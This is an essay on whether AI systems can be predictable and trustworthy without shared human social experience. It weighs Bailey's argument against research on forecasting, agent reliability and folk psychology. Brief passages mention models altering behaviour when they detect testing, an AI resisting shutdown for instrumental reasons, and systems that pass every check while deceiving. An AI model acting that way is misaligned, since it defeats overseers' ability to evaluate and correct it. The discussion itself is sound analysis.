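# Whether AI systems can be predictable and trustworthy without shared human social experience

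## The argument from shared human experience

The argument from shared human experience holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not merit trust because they have never had the social life that humans share. People can mostly predict one another and mostly expect decent conduct from one another. Proponents of the argument say this is because people grow up among others and reason about right and wrong knowing that others will judge them.

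Predictability is how well a particular observer can say in advance what an agent will do, given the information they have. Reliance means acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform, without assuming anything about motives. Trust is reliance plus a further attitude, which on most accounts is an expectation that the other will act as they should.

### Bailey's essay

Bailey (2023), in *Why humans can't trust AI*, put the argument to a general readership. Mark Bailey chairs the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University in the United States, and *Scientific American* reprinted his essay in October 2023 as *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*. He does not number his premises, but the reasoning comes apart roughly like this:

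1. Trusting someone requires being able to anticipate what they will do.
2. Trusting someone also requires expecting them to act as they should.
3. People can largely anticipate one another because they share the same human experience.
4. People can expect proper conduct from one another because common experience influences their values, and because they keep adjusting their moral reasoning to ethical standards and to what others think of them.
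5. Nobody can anticipate an AI system in this way, since its workings are opaque and it cannot explain its decisions.
6. An AI system does not adjust its behaviour to ethical norms or to how others perceive it.
7. So AI systems lack the qualities that would make them worthy of trust.

Much of Bailey's argument relies on one example. You are a passenger in a self-driving car when a small child runs into the road. The car must either hit the child or swerve and crash, perhaps injuring the people inside. A human driver would find the choice hard but could explain it afterwards, and Bailey thinks such an explanation supports trust because ethical norms and other people's expectations shape it. The car's software can't give such an explanation, and nobody can find the reason by inspecting its trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Bailey also uses the example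 to support his claim about norms, since the software might select hitting the child as the best course, "something most human drivers would instinctively avoid".

The example supports Bailey's argument less than it first seems to. An explanation given after the crash could not have helped the passenger predict what the driver would do. It can help predict what he does in a later crash, but only if his stated reason will govern his actions then. Bailey also says that the driver who avoids the child does so "instinctively". That is a reason to think people are predictable, but premise 4 relies on moral reasoning under the eyes of others, not on instinct.

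Even if shared experience makes people predictable to one another, it doesn't follow that anything without it is unpredictable. Astronomers predict eclipses, for example, without relying on shared experience. Bailey separately calls AI unpredictable because it is opaque. But to infer unpredictability from a lack of shared experience, he needs the unstated premise that shared experience is the only way to predict anything as complicated as a mind.

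His conclusion is also more guarded than his title. He says that if trustworthiness has predictable and normative elements, then AI "fundamentally lacks" what trust requires, but in the next sentence he hopes that research will make future systems worthy of trust. This hope is hard to reconcile with his conclusion if AI falls short because it has never lived a human life, since better research on explanation will not supply one. A human life is not strictly necessary for trustworthiness if research can close the gap.

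In the meantime, Bailey sees some use in human oversight. He cites the US Department of Defense, which requires a person either "in the loop", where the system recommends an action and the person initiates it, or "on the loop", where the system acts and the person can interrupt it. He doubts this will last, because chains of AI systems acting on one another will move too fast for anyone to step in. He also sounds less hopeful about understanding AI in his 2025 book. In a review for Air University Press, Ethan McGraw reports Bailey's view that humans may never fully understand how AI makes decisions, because AI and humans solve the same problems differently.

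### Downes's parody

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, answered with *Why humans can't trust humans*, which repeats Bailey's essay with "human" in place of "AI". In his version, brains have trillions of parameters that nobody can inspect, so there is a "human explainability problem", and raising humans who behave as others expect is "a significant challenge". He replaces the rule about keeping a person in the loop with constitutional checks and balances.

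This kind of substitution is a fair test because a sentence that stays true when the noun changes gives no reason to treat the two cases differently. Bailey's remarks about opacity do stay true. If unreadable parameters were enough to disqualify an agent from trust, they would disqualify spouses and doctors too. Downes therefore seriously weakens premise 5, or at least the half that infers unpredictability from opacity.

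Downes also weakens the half of the argument about explanations, though here he has to change more than the noun. Bailey's driver can explain his choice, whereas Downes's can only offer a rationalization "to falsely support trust." Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, make the same point seriously in an article for Warwick Business School. They write that people have no direct insight into their own neural circuits, and that the reasons people give are often plausible stories constructed afterward. (Whether anyone should believe an AI system's account of itself is a separate question.) In their view, people build trust by testing each other's reasons over time, asking what would have happened if things had been different and noticing when answers contradict earlier ones. They caution that a person or a system could pass every such check and still be deceiving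 the questioner.

Other people seem easier to understand than they are. In experiments reported in *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022), online respondents rated how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among respondents who had to explain the process in detail before rating it, the averages were 3.22 and 3.03. The pattern was similar when the decision-maker was a recruiter or a radiologist. *The Human Black-Box* attributes this illusion of understanding partly to projection, meaning that people assume the judge thinks as they do. In a further experiment, respondents' ratings fell by about 1.06 points after they tried to explain how a radiologist reads a scan, but by only 0.36 among those who had first described how they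 differed from a radiologist. These ratings measure a feeling of understanding, however, and someone with no idea how a judge weighs the evidence may still forecast the sentence rather well.

Downes's parody leaves other parts of Bailey's argument intact. It repeats the two requirements for trust word for word, and the joke depends on them. Bailey claims that AI ignores norms and other people's opinions. Simply replacing "AI" with "humans" would make that claim false, so Downes writes that "often" a human doesn't adjust. He also changes "humans are largely predictable" to "Some humans are largely predictable". Both qualifiers are concessions, since most people do adjust and most are predictable enough for traffic to flow and shops to open. Elsewhere, Downes states the serious point behind the parody more directly. He is wary of arguments that begin from something humans can do and AIs cannot,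 because they usually overrate the humans and underrate the AIs. That general objection doesn't settle whether this particular difference is real.

The parody even helps Bailey in one respect. If people are as opaque as machines and yet trust one another with some success, something other than transparency must explain that success, and shared experience is an obvious candidate. The philosopher Scott Hill develops a reply along these lines in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He is willing to grant that AI is no less transparent than people are, but he worries that its opacity is of a different kind. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, in similar environments, and vary little from one person to the next, whereas AI systems change fast and are built from very different data with very different goals. Some theorists fear that an AI system might choose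 to turn the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do, however opaque his reasoning. In Hill's more everyday example, human prejudice follows familiar patterns, but an algorithm may discriminate, and hide the discrimination, in new ways.

Hill's reply depends on two empirical claims, that people are alike and that AI systems vary, and he gives no measurements for either. The reply also changes the role of shared experience, which now matters because it makes people alike and their behavior familiar. In principle, an agent could become familiar in some other way. Hill allows that the relevant difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, and it changed slowly and had been observed for a long time. He also allows that strange new varieties of human would deserve the same suspicion as AI does now.

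### Language models and driving systems

Bailey's essay uses "AI" to cover self-driving cars, face recognition, credit scoring and programs that write poetry. His premises don't hold equally well for programs that converse and programs that drive. Both kinds use deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as using large amounts of computation to help models learn complex relationships from very large datasets. The model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and its parameters set the strength of the connections. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples and adjusting its parameters slightly to improve the output.

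A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. In this phase, called pre-training, the network receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to improve its prediction of what comes next. After "the child ran into the", it should give a high probability to "road" and a very low one to "sonnet". Predicting a vast body of writing well takes more than grammar, because much of that writing consists of people talking, arguing and explaining themselves. *The persona selection model*, by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, argues that the network must therefore learn to simulate the human-like characters who appear in text.

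Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, reinforce replies in which the assistant is knowledgeable and helpful, and suppress ineffective or harmful ones. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this mostly draws out and refines one of the characters made available by pre-training. They are less sure how complete this account is, or whether it will hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive. There is some reason for that doubt, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use.

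In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driverless-taxi company Waymo describes its own control system, which produces movement instead of text. One part of the network combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a picture of the objects around the car. Another part, which Waymo built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. The system uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car. Much of the training happens in simulation, where the software receives rewards and penalties for its actions.

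According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), models that combine vision and language are too slow for real-time control. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explains the need for a separate fast module with an example close to Bailey's child in the road, an object that appears from behind a parked car. So in Bailey's case, the component closest to verbal reasoning would contribute little to the swerve, and a human driver's powers of moral argument would probably contribute little either.

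Waymo's engineers have also added a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. The layer is partly AI, and the evidence for how well it works comes from the company. Because it rules out some paths in advance, it gives passengers a basis for predicting what the car will do that doesn't depend on shared social experience. It doesn't explain why the network proposed a path.

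Bailey's claim that an AI system's model of the world is "largely static" is roughly right for a single version of a system but wrong for a series of versions. A conversation does not normally change a language model's parameters, although it does affect the model's replies. Waymo retrains its driving software on events from the road and on feedback from riders and communities, then tests the result before releasing it. These changes come in batches, more slowly than a person adjusts after a social embarrassment, and engineers decide what counts as an improvement.

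### Four meanings of shared social experience

Bailey uses "the same human experience", "common experience" and "others' perceptions" interchangeably. These phrases could refer to at least four different things, and an AI system may have some of them without the others.

One part of shared human experience is having a similar body. Chater and Myers include this when they write that people trust each other because they share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and a repertoire of embodied experience. People tire, flinch and fear injury in similar ways, and each knows from experience roughly what a near miss on the road feels like. A language model has no body. A self-driving car has sensors and can crash, but it is very different from a human body.

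Another shared experience is being brought up in a culture, where older people correct a child until certain conduct becomes second nature. Post-training is a little like this. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues compare the company's position to that of a parent, but add that it has much greater influence than a parent and a commercial incentive. It is also unclear which culture Claude should be brought up in. A Lawfare article on the constitution observes that virtue ethics, which puts good character first, has usually presupposed a community with shared practices, whereas Claude's users live all over the world and hold radically different values.

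Shared experience can also mean continuing exposure to approval and punishment, which is the sense Bailey relies on in describing moral reasoning as a dynamic process. A driver knows beforehand that if he hits a child, he will face the parents, the police and his own neighbours. Developers reward and penalise an AI's outputs in training, but after release its behaviour is only loosely connected to such consequences. Askell and colleagues note that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as many instances at once, so a rebuke in one conversation need not reach any other. Some models can now tell a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This is an unwelcome development, and it makes Bailey's statement that AI does not respond to how others perceive it out of date.

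Finally, knowledge of all this can come from records. Someone who has never been to sea can learn a good deal from letters and logbooks about what sailors fear and what they punish. Language models have an enormous amount of this kind of knowledge about human life. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as having emerged "primarily from a vast wealth of human experience", but insist that it is not a human. Driving software learns from a much narrower record. Waymo used to rely heavily on data from people driving its cars by hand, but its cars have now driven far more miles by themselves, and the company uses data from those miles in training.

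## What it means for a system to be predictable

How well anyone can predict something depends on who is predicting, what they know, and how detailed the prediction has to be. A commuter who has caught the 8:15 for ten years knows that it runs late on Mondays, but a tourist on the same platform doesn't. Bailey, however, treats predictability as a property that people have and AI systems lack.

A system can be predictable at one level of detail and not at another. Someone watching a strong chess engine play a club player can be almost certain that the engine will win, but can't say which moves it will make. If they could, they would play as well as the engine. Another observer with a copy of the program and the same settings might be able to predict the moves too, by running the program, without understanding any of them.

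A habitual liar is also predictable up to a point. People who know him can predict that his next statement will be false, so they can answer a yes-or-no question by reversing what he says. If they ask where he hid the money, however, his answer rules out only one place. They can act on the expectation that he will lie, but nobody would say that they trust him. This is why Bailey needs his second premise, that trust also requires expecting someone to act as they should.

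An observer can't predict the next toss of a fair coin better than chance, but over 1,000 tosses, the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. Accuracy scores and crash rates for AI systems also predict frequencies over many cases. They can be accurate and still give a passenger very little basis for predicting how a self-driving car will respond to a child in the road ahead.

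### Unpredictability as forecasting error

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2023), which proposes the prediction of AI systems as a research field, formally defines a system's unpredictability relative to an observer. It is the smallest forecasting error the observer could achieve using any method available within a given budget of data and computing power. Better data can therefore make a system more predictable to an observer even if the system has not changed.

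The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting error. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a hypothetical example of six self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One does worse on winding roads and another does worse in fog. The performance of two others depends on both conditions, and the last two fail in no simple pattern. A passenger who can see the map but not the weather forecast could predict the first system's success quite well and the second's hardly at all. The average success rate does not show this difference.

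The effect also appears in real data from a competition in which AI agents had to find their way to rewards. Forecasts that used only the average success rate of all the agents had a Brier score of 0.248, barely better than predicting 50% every time. Using each agent's own average lowered the score to 0.176, and adding features of the task, such as the distance to the reward, lowered it to 0.148.

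If a system is itself random, extra information eventually stops improving forecasts of it. Suppose a weighted coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 70% on every toss, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, however long anyone studies the coin. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and they call the kind that more observation could remove epistemic. Bailey's complaint about opacity concerns epistemic uncertainty.

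By this definition, a system that fails at everything is perfectly predictable, so predictability alone is not a good goal. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends looking for systems that perform well and whose failures an observer can predict. It puts more weight on forecasting whether an output will be correct or safe than on forecasting every step, partly because people often use AI to produce things they couldn't produce themselves. The chess spectator, for example, would not need the engine if they could predict its moves.

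A statistical model can do the forecasting instead of a person. In one of the programme's examples, a small model forecast whether versions of GPT-3, an early language model, would reformat pieces of messy data correctly, using only features of the task and of the GPT-3 version. Skipping every case to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The model did this without any human experience, but it was predicting performance on a narrow task, and most of Bailey's concerns are broader.

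People can also be wrong about how well they predict a system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) ran an experiment with 200 participants, varying how randomly a program classified the sentiment of texts and whether it gave explanations. More randomness made participants' predictions of its output less accurate, but they didn't feel any less able to predict it. Explanations changed how able they felt to predict the output, but not how accurately they did so. Feeling more able to predict the program was somewhat associated with better predictions, while greater trust in it was associated with worse ones.

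### Grounds for a prediction

The most familiar basis for a prediction is a track record. If a colleague has met every deadline for five years, she will probably meet the next one. This works well while conditions stay the same. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well a track record still predicts behaviour when conditions change.

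Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, only two of which normally have good blood pressure. Overall, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B, and the AI has learned these effects exactly, so an observer can predict that it will prefer B. Then the hospital starts giving everyone a second drug that corrects blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to A or B with good blood pressure. The AI could therefore believe that 20% of patients would now do well on A and 80% on B, or that 80% would do well on A and 40% on B, and either belief would fit all the past data. The observer can't tell from the AI's record which of these it believes, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

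Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical AI is neither. An observer is more likely to be able to predict an agent if the new condition was already common in the old data, as it would be if most patients had started with good blood pressure. These results assume an agent that always picks what it believes is best and has learned the effects of its choices perfectly. Real systems don't fully meet these assumptions, which usually makes them harder to predict.

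The proof holds for any agent, human or machine, whose choices fit some model of causes and effects, whatever goes on inside it. A human doctor's past prescriptions would leave the same gap. If people still predict each other well in situations they have never seen each other in, they must be using something besides the record of past behavior, which shared experience might supply.

A track record also can't help predict an agent that doesn't exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom faced this problem in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so an artificial mind might be stranger than an alien. The alien would have evolved and would probably care about food, injury and its young, while an AI might care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom argues that such an agent could still be predictable,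 and he describes three ways to predict it.

The first is design. If the designers can give an agent a stable goal, then anyone who knows the goal can predict that the agent will pursue it. This is how the chess spectator knows that the engine will try to win. Waymo's passengers can likewise expect the car to obey certain limits, to the extent that the layer checking its path works. But while engineers write a rule about speed limits directly, they train a neural network by rewarding its outputs, and the goal it acquires may differ from the one they intended.

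Bostrom's second route is inheritance from a human template. A detailed digital copy of a human brain might keep the motives of the person it came from, though he adds that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Predicting such a copy would be like predicting another person by their likeness to yourself, and this is the only one of the three routes that relies on anything like shared experience. It also applies, more loosely, to language models, because they learn from human writing.

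The third route uses reasons that would apply to almost any agent with a goal. A chess spectator who doesn't know a player's plan can still predict that she won't give away her queen for nothing. Similarly, an agent that wants to achieve something next year generally has a reason to still exist then and to still have the same goal. Bostrom calls such aims convergent instrumental values. They are a better guide to the behavior of more intelligent agents, which are more likely to notice what would serve their goals.

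This last route gives predictions about an AI's means but few about its ends, and the predictions are not comforting. An observer who expects an AI to resist being switched off has predicted its behavior without gaining any reason to trust it, as with the liar. Bostrom gives exceptions to these predictions, one of which bears directly on trust. An agent that others won't deal with might choose to make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify that it has done so.

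Critics also dispute how widely this reasoning applies. One philosophical objection is that an agent with randomly selected desires is no more likely than not to favour its own survival or gather resources. A reply is that the models behind this objection leave out the kinds of action Bostrom had in mind. The disagreement is partly about which goals to count, and developers don't select goals at random.

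An observer who has nothing in common with an agent can still predict its behavior from its track record, design and instrumental reasons. Bailey's unstated premise, that only shared experience makes prediction possible, is therefore false as it stands. A weaker version might be true if these other grounds turn out to be poor for current AI systems, which depends on how those systems behave.

### Consistency and confidence in AI agents

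The largest set of measurements comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or access to a database, to carry out a task in several steps. The team wanted to separate reliability from average success, because an agent that always fails the same known tasks is easier to work with than one that fails equally often at random.

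To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two, with the same customer and policy. If approval is the right answer, the task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

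Outcome consistency shows how well someone with a long record of an agent's attempts at a task could forecast its next attempt at that same task. If they know the agent's success rate, p, and nothing else about the next run, their best forecast is p every time. This gives them a Brier score of p(1 − p), and outcome consistency is 1 minus four times that score.

The study's other measures concern the agent's confidence in its own work. For calibration, the researchers group runs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. An agent is well calibrated if about 80% of its runs succeed when it states 80%. For discrimination, they take every pair of one successful and one failed run and count how often the successful run had the higher confidence. They also compute a Brier score. The agent's overall score for "predictability" is based only on this last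 measure, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better.

An agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs, whatever the task, and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. But because its confidence never changes, it doesn't indicate which runs will fail. The table compares this agent with two others that have the same success rate.

| Agent | Consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall "predictability" |
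|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random on one run in ten and always states 90% | 0.64 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks and always states 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks, stating 0% on those and 100% on the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The discrimination figures count a tie as half, as is usual. The first two agents get the same "predictability" score, yet a user who keeps notes could soon forecast every run of the second agent and could never do so for the first. The overall score also rises with the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% is just as well calibrated as the first agent in the table, but it scores only 0.75.

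Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 tasks from tau-bench, in which the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks in tau-bench because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, which left smaller sources of variation such as rounding differences and server load.

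Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Calibration improved noticeably over the two years, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. The confidence of these newer models roughly matched how often they succeeded, but it did not reliably indicate which tasks they would fail.

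The figures may slightly overstate the agents' consistency. With only five runs per task, chance alone raises the average consistency score, so the agent that succeeds on 90% of runs would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64. The researchers also warn that an agent might need some deliberate randomness to reach its best accuracy, in which case their results might overestimate how reliable it can be. On GAIA, the figures may instead understate consistency, because the tasks involve a changing web and some of the variation may not come from the agent. The researchers tried only one set of tools and instructions on each benchmark, and another set might give different results.

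Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone using an AI to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, and also that an agent with perfect accuracy would automatically be perfectly consistent. But they reply that agents are still well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and until they reach it, two agents with the same average accuracy can be very different to work with.

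The study's main limitation for Bailey's argument is that it measures predictability using the agent's own confidence ratings. The researchers asked the agent for a rating after it had finished, with the whole record of its work in view. A person deciding whether to delegate a task has none of that information yet, and the researchers did not ask any people to make forecasts. Good calibration could help such a person decide whether to check the result, but not whether to delegate the task in the first place.

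### Repeated and scattered errors

Outcome consistency counts successes and failures, but it doesn't show whether the failures resemble one another. An agent that gives the same wrong answer every time is easier to anticipate, and to correct for, than one that gives a new wrong answer on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference with a standard piece of statistics, which splits average squared error into two parts:

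error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. If the right answer is 0, a system that always answers 2 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 0. A system that answers 2 or −2 at random has an average of 0, so it has no bias, but its variance is 4. Both have an average squared error of 4. An observer who knows the first system can predict its next answer exactly and subtract 2 to get the right one. An observer who knows the second can predict the size of its next error but not the direction, so they can't correct it.

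Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. They were interested in the measure because of an old worry that a very capable AI will steadily pursue a goal nobody intended. Such a failure would show up as bias. If failures are mostly variance, they will look more like industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

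In summer 2025 they tested models that are now old: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple choice they used a version of the split suited to probabilities, and for software they compared which tests the repaired code passed on each attempt.

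The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were more scattered.

The effect of model size was less consistent. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less scattered on easy questions but stayed as scattered or became slightly more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate toy problem, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curve. Bigger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so the remaining error was more scattered.

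Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number. This would help with the system that answers 2 or −2, whose average settles near 0, but not with the one that always answers 2. Averaging is also of little use when the AI acts in the world and can't undo its first attempt.

The paper drew sharp criticism, some of it about the word "incoherence". Critics pointed out that a model with very few errors would count as highly incoherent if they were scattered, and a broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. The researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and now write "error-incoherence". Their revised summary explains that the measure describes the kind of error, not how often errors happen. A system that is almost always right is therefore easy to predict even if its rare mistakes follow no pattern.

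Critics also accused the researchers of emphasising the experiments in which larger models looked more incoherent, when in most experiments incoherence fell or stayed level with size. The researchers replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of their three settings did show a clear rise. But one of those two was the toy problem, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by impression. The evidence for working language models is mixed, and in their revised summary Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and intelligence inconsistent.

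Another objection concerns comparisons of long and short reasoning on the same question. A long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can, and this might be due to the questions rather than the models. If so, longer reasoning doesn't by itself make a model erratic, but answers reached through longer reasoning would still be harder to predict.

The most serious disagreement is about extrapolating to much more capable systems. Critics said that small models that fail for lack of ability are little evidence about powerful ones that might fail because they have different goals. The researchers answered that measured trends have been a better guide to future AI than thought experiments, and that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would count as biased on their measure. That is true only if the system acts on that goal during the tests, because Hägele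 and colleagues can calculate bias only where they know the right answer. A system that behaved well on every such test and differently elsewhere would show no bias in the data. As with the medical AI, an observer would have to infer from a good record what the system will do under conditions the record doesn't cover.

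## How people predict one another: four accounts

People often have to predict each other in situations where they have no track record to rely on. Suppose Nora made a mistake in a report and has promised her colleague Sam that she will tell their manager about it on Friday. Since she made the promise, the manager has praised the report and begun to consider her for promotion. Sam has never seen her in a position like this, but he probably has some idea of what she will do.

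Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behavior by their beliefs, desires, character and roles. Philosophers disagree about how it works, which matters for Bailey's argument. One account holds that Sam can predict Nora only because her mind works like his, while another holds that he could predict almost anything that pursues its goals sensibly.

### Theory theory

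According to theory theory, Sam predicts Nora by applying general principles about minds to what he knows of her situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example that someone who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to take that action. Most people couldn't state such principles, but theory theorists think they know them tacitly, much as speakers know the grammar of their language.

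Sam knows that Nora wants to keep her word and that she believes she can do so by speaking to the manager. But he also knows that she wants the promotion and that she believes she could lose the job by speaking up. Sam can't use the principle alone to predict what she will do when these desires conflict. He needs further generalizations about which desires people in general, or people like Nora, usually act on.

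Theory theorists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes three main views. Some hold that the core of the theory is innate. Others, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, hold that children work it out from evidence, as scientists do. A third group thinks that children acquire it from their culture, as they do reading. Some evidence suggests that culture matters. About 80% of the preschool children tested in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany understood that people can have different beliefs before they understood that someone can be unaware of a fact. Chinese and Iranian children learned these in the opposite order.

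If theory theory is right, Sam can predict Nora without resembling her, as long as her behaviour follows the principles he applies. An agent raised outside human society might not follow them. Sam's predictions would then fail until he learned principles that did fit, as people do with an unfamiliar animal. Some philosophers doubt that ordinary folk psychology could be extended to such agents. Stephen Stich argued that people attribute beliefs partly by comparing others with themselves, which makes the practice a poor guide to very young children and animals. This is an objection to using the human theory on unusual subjects, but it doesn't rule out a better theory for them.

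### Simulation theory

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed a rival account in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later developed it. They argue that Sam can use his own decision-making to predict Nora's, so he doesn't need a theory of how people make decisions. He imagines that he made the mistake and the promise, and that he badly wants the promotion. He then decides what he would do given these pretended beliefs and desires, and attributes that decision to Nora. Simulation theorists say this process runs "off-line", because Sam doesn't act on the decision himself.

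Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or build a model and test it. In simulation theory, Sam uses himself as the model.

Simulation theory explains some characteristic mistakes. If Sam would happily confess to anything, he has to set his own boldness aside to simulate someone more timid, which takes effort. People often fail to make such adjustments. For example, they tend to assume that others share their knowledge. Simulation theorists count these egocentric errors as evidence for their view.

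Huntington's disease provides another kind of evidence, because it can damage a person's capacity to feel disgust. People affected in this way also have trouble recognising disgust in other people's faces, even though they can see the faces well and know what disgust is. We would expect this if people recognised the emotion by partly reproducing it. But the same patients can still recognise disgust from visual cues other than the face, so they seem to have a second method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists now think that people use both simulation and theory, though nobody has established how much each contributes.

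Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer will depend on what he knows about physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people are similar to each other in the relevant ways, while a person is nothing like a bridge. When Sam reasons from Nora's beliefs, his mind goes through much the same steps as hers, and he doesn't need to know that they are alike for this to happen.

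They do have to be alike, which makes this account the closest of the four to Bailey's claim that people can anticipate each other because they share the same experience. They don't have to be alike in every way, because Heal limits simulation to rational steps from one thought to another. If Nora had taken an unfamiliar drug, Sam couldn't work out its effects by imagining that he had taken it too. He would have to find out what it does. So he might be able to simulate the reasoning of an agent raised outside human society, if it reasoned as he does and he knew what it believed and wanted. He would be much worse at predicting reactions that depend on having a human body, such as disgust.

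### The intentional stance

Dennett's own account, which he calls taking the intentional stance, requires less. In *Mind-making practices* (2015), the philosopher Victoria McGeer describes his method in three steps. The observer works out what a creature ought to believe, given what it can perceive, then what it ought to want, given its needs, and finally what it ought to do, given those beliefs and desires. This is how people know that a squirrel will run up a tree when a dog barks.

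Sam could reason that Nora ought to know the auditors will find the mistake in the spring, that she ought to want to keep her manager's confidence, and that the best way to keep it is to own up before the mistake is found. He would therefore predict that she will speak on Friday. He doesn't have to suppose that her head contains a separate item for each of these beliefs and desires. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are very useful in calculations even though nobody can find one by cutting an object open.

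The intentional stance works on anything that behaves roughly as a rational agent would, whatever its origins. McGeer argues that any animal with flexible behaviour must behave this way to some extent, or it wouldn't survive. It doesn't have to understand the standards of rationality or try to follow them.

Growing up outside human society therefore doesn't, in principle, make an agent unpredictable, but the observer still has to know what the agent wants. This is fairly easy with a squirrel, which needs food and safety. It would be much harder with something that had not evolved, like Bostrom's imagined counter of sand grains. Nora's case is also hard if the auditors are unlikely to notice anything. Either protecting her promotion or keeping her word could then be rational, depending on which she cares about more, and Sam can't work out which that is just by assuming she is rational.

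People apply this way of thinking widely. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. The viewers readily described what the shapes thought and wanted, and their descriptions were surprisingly similar. This shows how easily people see things as agents, but the viewers' agreement doesn't show that they could predict what the shapes would do.

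### The holism problem

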